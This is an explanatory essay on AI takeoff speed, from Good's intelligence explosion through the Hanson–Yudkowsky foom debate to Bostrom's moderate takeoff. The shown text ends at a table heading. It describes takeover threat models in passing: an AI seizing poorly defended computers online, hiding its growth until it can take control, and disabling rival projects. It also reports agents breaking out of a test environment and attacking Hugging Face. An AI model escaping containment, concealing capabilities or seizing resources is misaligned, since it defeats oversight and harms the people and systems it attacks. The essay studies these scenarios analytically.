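# How AI takeoff scenarios lasting months to years emerged from the foom debate

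## What AI takeoff means and how its speed is described

AI takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability, or somewhat below it, to AI far beyond human ability. The questions are how long this would take and whether anyone could still step in during that time if things went wrong. LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion took place, gives the usual definition, in which takeoff starts at some threshold of capability, often human level, and ends with a system that is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

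Estimates of how long takeoff would last range from minutes to centuries, and some people expect no takeoff at all. Writers have mostly sorted these estimates into "fast" and "slow", but the two words have caused considerable confusion. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, compiled about a dozen meanings because the people he asked repeatedly meant something different from what he had assumed.

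### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, while a takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2048 has a short timeline but expects a long takeoff. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence three months later has a long timeline but expects a short takeoff.

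*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes a statement in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out timelines and takeoff speeds as a grid. AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI of about human breadth and ability) could come soon or late, and the move from there to more powerful successors could be quick or slow. Altman preferred soon and slow, partly because an early start would leave less "compute overhang", meaning existing computing hardware that a new system could use at once. A reader replied that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. One of the post's two authors largely agreed, and added that companies probably have more direct control over when AGI arrives than over the pace that follows.

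Takeoff speed and timeline length are logically separate, but they tend to be correlated in forecasts, though people disagree about the direction. Another reader of the same post argued that a slow takeoff implies a shorter timeline, because tools that help with AI research arrive early and make later advances come sooner. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says nearly the opposite, that anyone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects a longer wait for fully automated science. The two claims may be compatible, because the reader was considering how early AI begins to help with research, while Cotra was considering how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

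Cotra also suspects that people now disagree more about takeoff than about when AGI will arrive. She writes that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI within a few years but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

### Good's argument

The main reason for expecting a takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence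 Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit that the process can repeat, with each AI building a successor that is better than itself at building AI. This is called recursive self-improvement. Good also attached a condition that later retellings often drop. In a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

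Good's argument leaves open how long each round of improvement takes and how much it yields. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

A process can feed on itself and still be slow enough for people to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued since the 2000s that takeoff could be very sudden, gives an example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. But a small share of those neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products, so the total doubled only every two minutes. The physicists let the reaction run for twenty-eight minutes and then shut it down. If the neutrons released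 immediately had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he did not intend the example as an argument by analogy.

### Duration, continuity and locality

Yudkowsky also observed that the familiar positions on the intelligence explosion lie on a single spectrum, which combines several dimensions that might vary independently. At least three matter for reading the literature on takeoff: how long it lasts, whether it comes in jumps, and whether it happens within one project or across the whole economy.

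The duration of a takeoff depends on how much progress separates human-level AI from superintelligence and how quickly that progress happens, both of which are unknown. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. To turn that speed into a duration, suppose the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence equals ten years of progress at today's pace. At ten times today's pace, the takeoff lasts one year. At three times, it lasts more than three years, and at a hundred times, about five weeks. Nobody has measured the gap, so the ten years is an assumption, and two people who agree about the acceleration can still disagree by years about how long the takeoff would last.

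Most writers measure takeoff speed in calendar time, though Barnett notes some dissent. Tobias Baumann, who has written on how to define a soft takeoff, allows for "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of economic growth, and "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. Others would prefer to count the work people need to do to make the systems safe, which bears more directly on the outcome but is much harder to measure.

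Continuity is the absence of large jumps in capability. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains it in terms of surprise. In a continuous takeoff, people who extrapolate from past trends are roughly right about what comes next. Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied discontinuities in technology, measures surprise in years. When an advance lands well above the earlier trend, she calculates how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement.

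The definition's weak point is that it depends on which trend the forecaster extrapolates. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, as Barnett notes, so a forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous hundred years would have been badly wrong. Under a strict reading, that makes the Industrial Revolution a discontinuity, although it took generations. A forecaster who looked further back and expected each mode of growth to give way to a faster one might have been less surprised.

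A continuous takeoff can be very fast. If a measure of AI ability doubles every month, each month's gain is predictable from the earlier trend, yet after a year the measure stands at about 4,000 times its starting value. Cotra and Piper give a more concrete example in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. A laboratory trains AI that can fully replace its human employees, which lets it multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. If those AIs then work on AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The figures are conjecture, but the scenario doesn't require an unusual breakthrough.

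Locality describes how concentrated a takeoff is. In a local takeoff, one project pulls so far ahead that the rest of the world cannot restrain it, as in the scenario Yudkowsky defended in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In a non-local takeoff, many firms and countries advance together, and AI contributes to growth across the economy. Writers also use "unipolar" and "multipolar", or "individual" and "collective", for roughly this contrast. Intermediate cases are possible. Eric Drexler, who expects AI to develop as a collection of separate services, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, from a world in which everyone works to improve a system to one in which a single system improves only itself.

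The label "slow" has been especially misleading here. People often apply it to Hanson because he doubted that one project would outrun all the others. But in his own model of an economy with machine intelligence, world output doubles in a matter of months. Barnett seems plainly right to call it inaccurate to say that Hanson expected slow growth in AI capabilities.

A local takeoff can also be long and continuous. Suppose a single government project controls nearly all the world's advanced chips. Its systems go from human level to far beyond it over eight years, improving a little each quarter, while every rival stays three years behind.

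In practice the properties influence each other. A short takeoff tends to favour whoever is ahead at the start, even if several projects begin it almost level. If the leader advances ten times as fast as today, a rival six months behind trails by five years of progress at today's rate. Ord gives this as a reason recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and Cotra describes an extreme version in which a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology.

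### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose that AI first gives its developers useful help in 2024, matches human researchers in 2029 and far exceeds them in 2030. Two people who agree on all these dates could still report different takeoff lengths, because counting from the first useful AI gives six years and counting from human level gives one.

This ambiguity already affects how people describe the present. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and described the use of AI tools in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". By July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with the view of Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research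 Group. OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jackson granted that they had crossed a boundary, but he did not think the singularity had begun, because they were pursuing a task that humans had assigned and OpenAI could still shut them down.

The figures that Chan and colleagues collect are consistent with either starting point for takeoff. Anthropic, another leading AI developer, reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. If these self-reported figures are accurate, a takeoff measured from the first useful AI is well under way. Yet Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, and a takeoff measured from the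 point when AI matches human researchers across the board has not started.

Measuring takeoff from different starting points also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately use the term for a weaker system. Such a system arrives earlier and is further from superintelligence, so their takeoffs look longer than they would under a stricter definition.

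Definitions of takeoff's end point also vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets it at an intelligence vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity, while the LessWrong definition adds the power to control civilization's fate. AI could meet these definitions at different times. Baumann argues that AI will probably surpass people in some fields long before others, so there may be no single moment at which it becomes "human-level" or "superintelligent". He would rather track how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises.

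Cotra proposes describing takeoff speed by the pace of physical technology. If AI in 2028 could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI speeds up its own research through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly advances during those months, then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop must also include the physical side of AI production, such as chipmaking. The change still takes only years, but it is more gradual and people outside the laboratories see more of it coming. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect research only to speed up modestly or to keep its current pace, which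 amounts to no takeoff.

An advantage of her measure is that outsiders could observe it. But it would show the change later than a measure of AI ability would, and the delay would span the same months in which proponents of the fast view expect software to improve rapidly.

### The intermediate tempo

A takeoff has an intermediate tempo if it lasts from a few months to a few years, measured between whichever start and end points the source uses. Bostrom's moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, overlaps with this range. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and this can also overlap with the range.

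The older vocabulary had no separate category for takeoffs lasting months to years. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, an early wiki entry, divides takeoffs into soft ones, which last years or decades, and hard ones, which take minutes, days or months. This groups an eight-month takeoff with one that takes minutes, and a two-year takeoff with one that takes decades. Barnett's catalogue does include a "semihard" takeoff, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, but Barnett says he can say little about it except that it lies between soft and hard.

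The length of a takeoff matters for loss of control because people need time to notice that a system is behaving badly, test a remedy and put it in place before a more capable system arrives. AI may not speed up these responses as much as it speeds up the danger. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time.

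## Foom and gradual growth in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing, in a long series of blog posts, over how much time people would have to respond. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the posts under the name "foom", the word for the sudden jump that Yudkowsky expected. Hanson also expected fast growth, with the economy doubling within months or possibly weeks, though later readers often contrast foom with gradual growth. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about who would be growing that fast.

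### Yudkowsky's case for weeks or hours

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of single molecules), which the AI could start developing by ordering custom proteins from laboratories that deliver within seventy-two hours.

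Yudkowsky mentioned weeks and years but not months, which leaves out a takeoff of half a year. He gave no separate reason for excluding one, so only his general argument about self-improvement could rule it out.

That argument starts from the difference between spending returns and reinvesting them. Suppose a bond pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought human history resembles the second case only in part, because people reinvest their knowledge but the brain algorithms they think with have stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be reinvesting in the thinking itself. He used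 these equations to explain why he expected a break with past trends, but he did not believe that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like them.

"Hard Takeoff", the follow-up post, gives several reasons why such an AI might speed up abruptly, including one from biology. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, so evolution apparently did not need exponentially more brain for each step up in intelligence. Chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, yet humans can do vastly more. He took this to suggest, "lightly", that a mind may become far more powerful once a last component is in place. He conceded that many adaptations could have accumulated since the two lineages separated, and that the comparison might not apply at all to AI that human programmers build.

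Another reason is that an AI might find large resources already available, which Yudkowsky called an overhang. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many. If it uses the new hardware inefficiently, ten thousand times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast. The fifty years of work would then take five, which is too slow for a foom. Yudkowsky argued that the gains compound, because every later software improvement runs on ten thousand times as much hardware and so does more to produce the next one.

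Yudkowsky suspected a subtler hardware overhang in processor speed. A chip of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the first program that thinks well might also think very quickly.

Yudkowsky expected a further jump when an AI came to understand AI theory as well as human researchers do, for example well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Such a system could redesign the whole process that produces its improvements, and he placed "the real FOOM" at this point.

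### The keyhole

None of these reasons establishes how long a takeoff would last, so Yudkowsky needed another premise to rule out a slower one. He argued that when a chain of improvements feeds back into itself, it should either peter out or explode. A soft takeoff would require diminishing returns that offset the AI's growing ability almost exactly, with "bumps and rough patches in exactly the right places" to keep progress smooth through every change of hardware. He compared this to flying through a keyhole and thought it very unlikely.

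Readers remember this part of the debate as a binary. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* reprints a LessWrong wiki summary which says that recursive self-improvement will either "flatline, or FOOM", and calls the likelihood of progress on a human scale "unbelievably low".

But in "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky also wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively, because real development would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and recursion would amplify even small irregularities. A reader pointed out that without numbers, Yudkowsky had no basis for allowing a foom of hours or days while excluding one of half a year.

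Yudkowsky replied that these were different problems. An astronomer who can't say exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go may still be able to estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. Human timescales are a narrow band among all the speeds at which a mind might improve, so he expected AI to improve either faster or slower than that.

The reply works if the speed of AI is unconnected to the speed of people. The reader argued that the two are connected, because people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and even a very intelligent system would depend for a time on the human economy for its parts. He was questioning only the trajectory for the first year or decade, and over that period human timescales look more like the natural starting point than a coincidence. His argument seems stronger than the reply.

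A simpler problem is that an explosive curve can also take a long time. Suppose an AI's ability y grows according to dy/dt = my², starting from y = 1. This curve has no finely balanced diminishing returns, and it reaches infinity after a time of 1/m. If m is 50 per year, that takes about a week. If m is 0.5 per year, it takes two years, with ability doubling in the first year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that. Another reader made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's equation, pointing out that it can't be used to tell fast growth from slow until somebody estimates m. Researchers have since tried to make such estimates by studying the returns to software research.

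The slower curve also shows that the measured length of a takeoff depends heavily on the starting point. By the time ability has grown tenfold, only about ten weeks of the two years remain, so an observer who starts measuring then would report a takeoff of weeks. The blogger Scott Alexander describes Yudkowsky's view in a similar way in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, before turning to Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange with Christiano. On Alexander's account, the whole process could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring, but not decades.

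The keyhole argument is still a fair reason to doubt that progress would continue at its familiar pace for decades after AI takes over AI research. It doesn't rule out a takeoff lasting six months or two years.

Readers disagreed about whether the extra time would help. One thought that if foom can't start until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might get years or decades of warning. Another thought six months would make no practical difference, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it could take control suddenly.

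### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson came to the question of speed from economic history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, Hanson (1998) suggested that the world economy, then doubling every fifteen years, might move within about fifty years to a mode in which it doubles in between one month and four years.

The full argument is in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper that he revised in 2000. He took 54 estimates of total world output, going back two million years, and fitted a sequence of growth modes to them. Within a mode the economy doubles at a steady rate. Now and then a faster way of growing appears, starts out as a tiny share of the economy, and eventually dominates it. For comparison he added the earlier growth of animal brains. His preferred version of the model gives these figures:

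| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times as fast |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times as fast |

The 6.3-year doubling time is shorter than any yet observed, because in this version the shift from farming to industry is long and still under way. To project the next mode, Hanson divided 6.3 years by each of the three past accelerations, which gave doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

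He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the version of the model. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It splits the industrial revolution into two smaller accelerations, one to a doubling time of 58 years and one to 15. If the next acceleration resembles one of those, the economy would double every year or every four years. If it resembles an older one, the doubling time would be between two and a half and about five weeks. The data are therefore consistent with doubling times from weeks to four years, depending largely on how one describes the industrial revolution.

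Hanson tested his method by using only data up to 1900 to forecast growth to 2000. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold, mostly because it placed the industrial transition too late. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, and he concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. One of his methods for dating the next growth mode put its arrival in 1976 or 1996.

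A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a more general weakness of such exercises, which is that any curve fits if a modeller declares it the true one and only adds an error term. The commenter also thought the historical data so poor that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal argument. Hanson's own claim became more modest in one respect. In the December version of the same paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

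The doubling time describes the economy once the new mode dominates. The transition takes longer. In one example, Hanson assumed a final doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a transition as smooth as the one from farming to industry. In 2041, which he set as the first year anyone would notice the new mode, it raises the growth rate by only 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy is growing by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the change to happen "within five years".

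That is long enough for governments to pass laws and firms to change course, but it is hardly gradual in the ordinary sense. People born before the transition would see the economy go from doubling about three times in a working lifetime to doubling many times a year.

### Emulations go foom

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post from November 2008, Hanson also worked through the arrival of whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Many investors would race to build the first usable emulation. The winner might become fabulously rich, but Hanson thought its rivals would be too close behind for it to take over the world.

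Output doubles within months in Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence because, as Yudkowsky explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, owners can freely turn computers into skilled labour. Training a skilled human worker takes decades, while a firm with a working emulation can copy it onto another computer. The model contains no mind smarter than an existing human, so its growth does not rely on the recursive improvement in intelligence on which Yudkowsky's argument depends.

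### The dispute over locality

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky wrote that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson had objected to the "local" part.

In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson summarised Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. Hanson found this the hardest part to believe, because a growth rate such as doubling in an hour was far out of proportion to earlier trends and to what other AI researchers had told him. He said the timescale mattered so much because a week is far shorter than the lead one team usually has over another, and shorter than the time rivals need to react. Over five years, rivals would have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader had learned.

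Hanson had opened the debate with a thought experiment about locality. An imaginary company, UberTool, plans to develop tools that help improve one another. It will keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools, and he led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand professionals early forms of hypertext, email and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson thought that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as the key ones, which he did not think Engelbart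 had missed. He thought the small insights usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a 2010 post, Hanson argued that minds and cities also improve gradually, because nobody ever knows enough to redesign one from scratch.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because better tools helped the team work but did not improve the brains that designed the tools. He placed most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its next input, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AIs than for human tool teams.

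Their disagreement stemmed from different views of what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the architecture of minds to matter most. Hanson had more sympathy for Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who concluded from his famous self-improving program, Eurisko, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat then spent decades having people enter common-sense knowledge by hand into a system named Cyc. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless and said that a chimpanzee's mind was hugely more sophisticated. Hanson defended Cyc's premise more than its details. If knowledge matters more than architecture, a small team with a clever design has less chance of getting far ahead of everyone else, since it must still gather the knowledge.

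The two men debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm, and the book includes a transcript. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Because the motion was about control, a person could accept Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks and still take either side.

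Yudkowsky expected a very short takeoff inside one project, while Hanson expected a transition of some years across the whole economy, ending in growth so fast that the economy would double several times a year. The contrast between "foom" and "gradual" therefore describes both positions poorly. Neither defended a slow takeoff in the everyday sense, and neither spent much effort on a third case, in which a single project pulls ahead over a year or two.

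### Yudkowsky's restatement of 2013

Yudkowsky stated the disagreement more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. For him, the central question was how much extra intelligence an AI gets from reinvesting the intelligence it already has. He described three possible answers, using k, the number of new neutrons per neutron in his Chicago example, as a metaphor for those returns.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Each gain in ability requires exponentially more resources than the last, and a million artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one, so AI never becomes a cheap replacement for most skilled people. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one on short timescales. The AI improves by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

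Yudkowsky described an intermediate scenario, an "intelligence combustion", with k slightly above one. AIs at first do a small part of the world's intellectual work and then a growing share. Growth speeds up continuously until output takes between a month and a year to double. The upheaval is unprecedented but leaves people "some chance to react". He attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

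By 2013, Yudkowsky, the main proponent of foom, had named the middle case "intelligence combustion" in his paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". The paper describes a much less stark range of positions than "flatline or foom", but its middle case includes Hanson's other assumptions, that AI progress depends on contributions from the whole world economy and that no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment as an open problem. He proposed that people on each side write down their assumed returns as explicit curves, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

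### Hanson's later restatements

Hanson's view has changed little since. In 2023 he restated it, predicting a transition "that lasts roughly a decade", after which the economy would double every few months or faster (quoted in Liron Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, 2023). He considers AI the most likely cause, perhaps as brain emulations and perhaps in stranger forms. Another transition, to a still faster mode of growth, might follow a year or two later.

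Hanson has moved his expected date for takeoff later, but he still expects the takeoff itself to last five to ten years. In 1998 he wrote of the next fifty years or so, in 2000 of the next century, and in 2023 of "the next few centuries". In a 2024 debate with Shapira, he said that human-level AI might take a hundred years, judging by how slowly machines have replaced human workers. His main scenario still had the economy's doubling time falling from fifteen years to about two months.

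Hanson also considers a decade plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal that an AI does not do what its owners want. For foom to cause a disaster, he argues, one small venture would have to find an extremely potent innovation and keep it from everyone else while its system grew. The system would also have to have its own plans and goals, manage enormous internal coordination problems, and diverge from its owners' aims without their noticing in time.

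Shapira's main objection is that Hanson gives no rule for when a historical trend applies. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, one studies the energy it releases and what that energy does. The usual length of economic transitions is irrelevant, but one knows this only after looking at the mechanism. Shapira thinks AI should be studied the same way, and that its mechanism gives good reason to expect runaway improvement beyond a threshold somewhere near human ability.

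Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating the rate and was only appealing to uncertainty. He added that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, since it becomes superintelligent only after that growth. This is a good point against some versions of the foom story. Another commenter replied that the owners might miss the early growth anyway, because in 2023 companies had no reliable measure of dangerous capabilities and nothing that would automatically halt a training run.

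Three past transitions are weak evidence for how long a fourth would take. Even if the estimate of a decade is right, it describes the world economy, while the time available for testing depends on how quickly a particular company's system improves. Hanson can treat these timescales as the same only because he expects no system to outgrow the economy around it, a claim Yudkowsky had disputed from the start.

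## Bostrom's moderate takeoff of months or years

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives takeoffs lasting months or years their own category. He measures a takeoff from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has today's reference works and tools to when machine intellect is far beyond all of humanity's combined. He distinguishes three kinds of takeoff by length.

| Takeoff | Length | What people could do while it lasted |
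|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply institutions and security systems that already exist |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place |

The boundaries are loose. Weeks appear in none of the three definitions, although Bostrom's next chapter counts them as fast.

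### What people could do in the time available

Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff would give people some chance to respond but little time to analyse the situation, compare remedies or solve difficult coordination problems. They would not be able to design and introduce a new political system, surveillance regime or network security protocol before the takeoff ended.

A project could keep a moderate takeoff secret among a small group of insiders, as in a covert military programme, whereas a slow takeoff leaves plenty of time for news to get out. If intelligence agencies were already watching the most promising projects, the host government could nationalise one that showed signs of takeoff, or shut it down. The response therefore depends heavily on whether anybody with authority was paying attention beforehand, and in 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were.

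He also expected turmoil. If cheap digital workers entered the labour market over a few years, laid-off employees might press governments for higher unemployment benefits, a guaranteed income or a tax on firms that used such workers. He doubted that any concessions they won would last unless people somehow built them into permanent structures of power. Upheaval might hinder a well-organised response, or it might allow more radical measures than would be possible in calmer times.

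Takeoff length also affects how many projects are still competing at the end. Bostrom estimated how far the leading country was ahead of the next in six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and human spaceflight. The gaps were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A fast takeoff would end before a rival that far behind had begun its own, while several projects could go through a slow one at the same time. A moderate takeoff lasts about as long as these gaps, so either outcome is possible.

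One project may reach superintelligence well before another even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff of one year in which the leader is six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system drives most of its own improvement, and another three to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve, while its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. By then the leader could have disabled its competitors.

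### Why Bostrom doubted a slow takeoff

Bostrom did not rank a moderate takeoff below a fast one. His conclusion was that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely" than a slow one, which he could not exclude. He admitted that history offered no precedent for either of the quicker kinds, since the agricultural and industrial revolutions took far longer. His case rested on a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

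Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom said the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during a takeoff. Once a machine reached human level, its promise would attract money and researchers, and later the machine would do most of the work of improving itself. Growth could then be extremely quick if it needed only better software or existing computers. If it needed new computers or factories, it would take longer, which is one way a takeoff could be moderate.

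He also thought recalcitrance might fall around human level. A project that had shown success could buy more computers. A system that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Or programmers might lack one key insight for years, and once they found it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it.

These arguments drew objections at once. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, sets out the chapter as a ten-step argument and then rejects it. The step it identifies as most controversial is the claim that strong effort and low recalcitrance will either produce explosive growth directly or bring the crossover close. The post uses Google to show how distant a crossover can be. If Google made searching 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they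 would save 0.05% of their time, so the company's next round of improvements would come only 1.0005 times as fast. A project has to supply a great deal of its own input before such feedback matters.

The post also gives one example to test the idea that attention speeds up progress. Government funding for renewable energy jumped around 1980, after the oil crisis, yet several measures of progress in the technologies followed surprisingly straight lines.

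A participant in the same discussion disputed the idea that a machine reaching human level would still have a library of unread text to learn from, arguing that developers would probably have used such an obvious resource earlier, leaving little to gain from it. Another suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, but conceded that one would then have to explain why the ability to read arrives so suddenly. The first participant was right about language models, which learned from a large part of the internet while they were still well below human level in most respects.

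Critics have also rejected the "key insight" argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "grossly implausible", given sixty years of slow but steady progress in AI and the complexity of human intelligence. Bostrom presented it only as something that could happen. The argument still holds in that form, but it gives little indication of how likely a short takeoff is.

### A takeoff of about a year

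Bostrom did put numbers into the formula once. Suppose that people outside the system apply a constant amount of effort, c, and that recalcitrance falls in proportion as the system's intelligence, I, rises. Recalcitrance is then 1/I, and

dI/dt = c / (1/I) = cI

This is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom assumed a doubling time of eighteen months, roughly in line with past improvements in computing. At the crossover the system's own effort, which he sets equal to I, has grown to match the human effort c. From then on both contribute:

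dI/dt = (c + I)I

Starting from I = c, the time needed to reach any later level is

t = (1/c) ln(2I / (c + I))

However large I becomes, the fraction inside the logarithm never reaches 2. The whole explosion therefore takes less than ln 2 / c, which is one of the old doubling times. In Bostrom's example, the system becomes a thousand times as capable in just under eighteen months.

With an old doubling time of twelve months, the same equation gives a takeoff lasting about a year after the crossover. The system's capability doubles after five months, reaches eight times its starting level after ten, and reaches a thousand times that level about half a day before the year ends. Anyone deciding whether to intervene would therefore see moderate gains for most of the year and nearly all of the growth in the last two months.

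The result depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance behaves. If the system improves at the same pace at the crossover but recalcitrance stays constant from then on, the equation becomes dI/dt = c(c + I), and the thousandfold gain takes about nine years. If recalcitrance rises, the gain takes even longer.

Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance would fall because computing had improved exponentially under roughly constant effort. In a note, he concedes that effort had in fact grown, as the chip industry spent more and employed more people, but he suggests that gains in software might make up the difference. Without those gains, the historical record gives much weaker support for falling recalcitrance, and so for a takeoff of a year or two.

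### Two years or thirty

Before the book appeared, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked AI researchers how long the transition to superintelligence would take. They collected the answers in 2012 and 2013 and reported them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked respondents to suppose that a machine could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years.

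Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The table gives the median answers.

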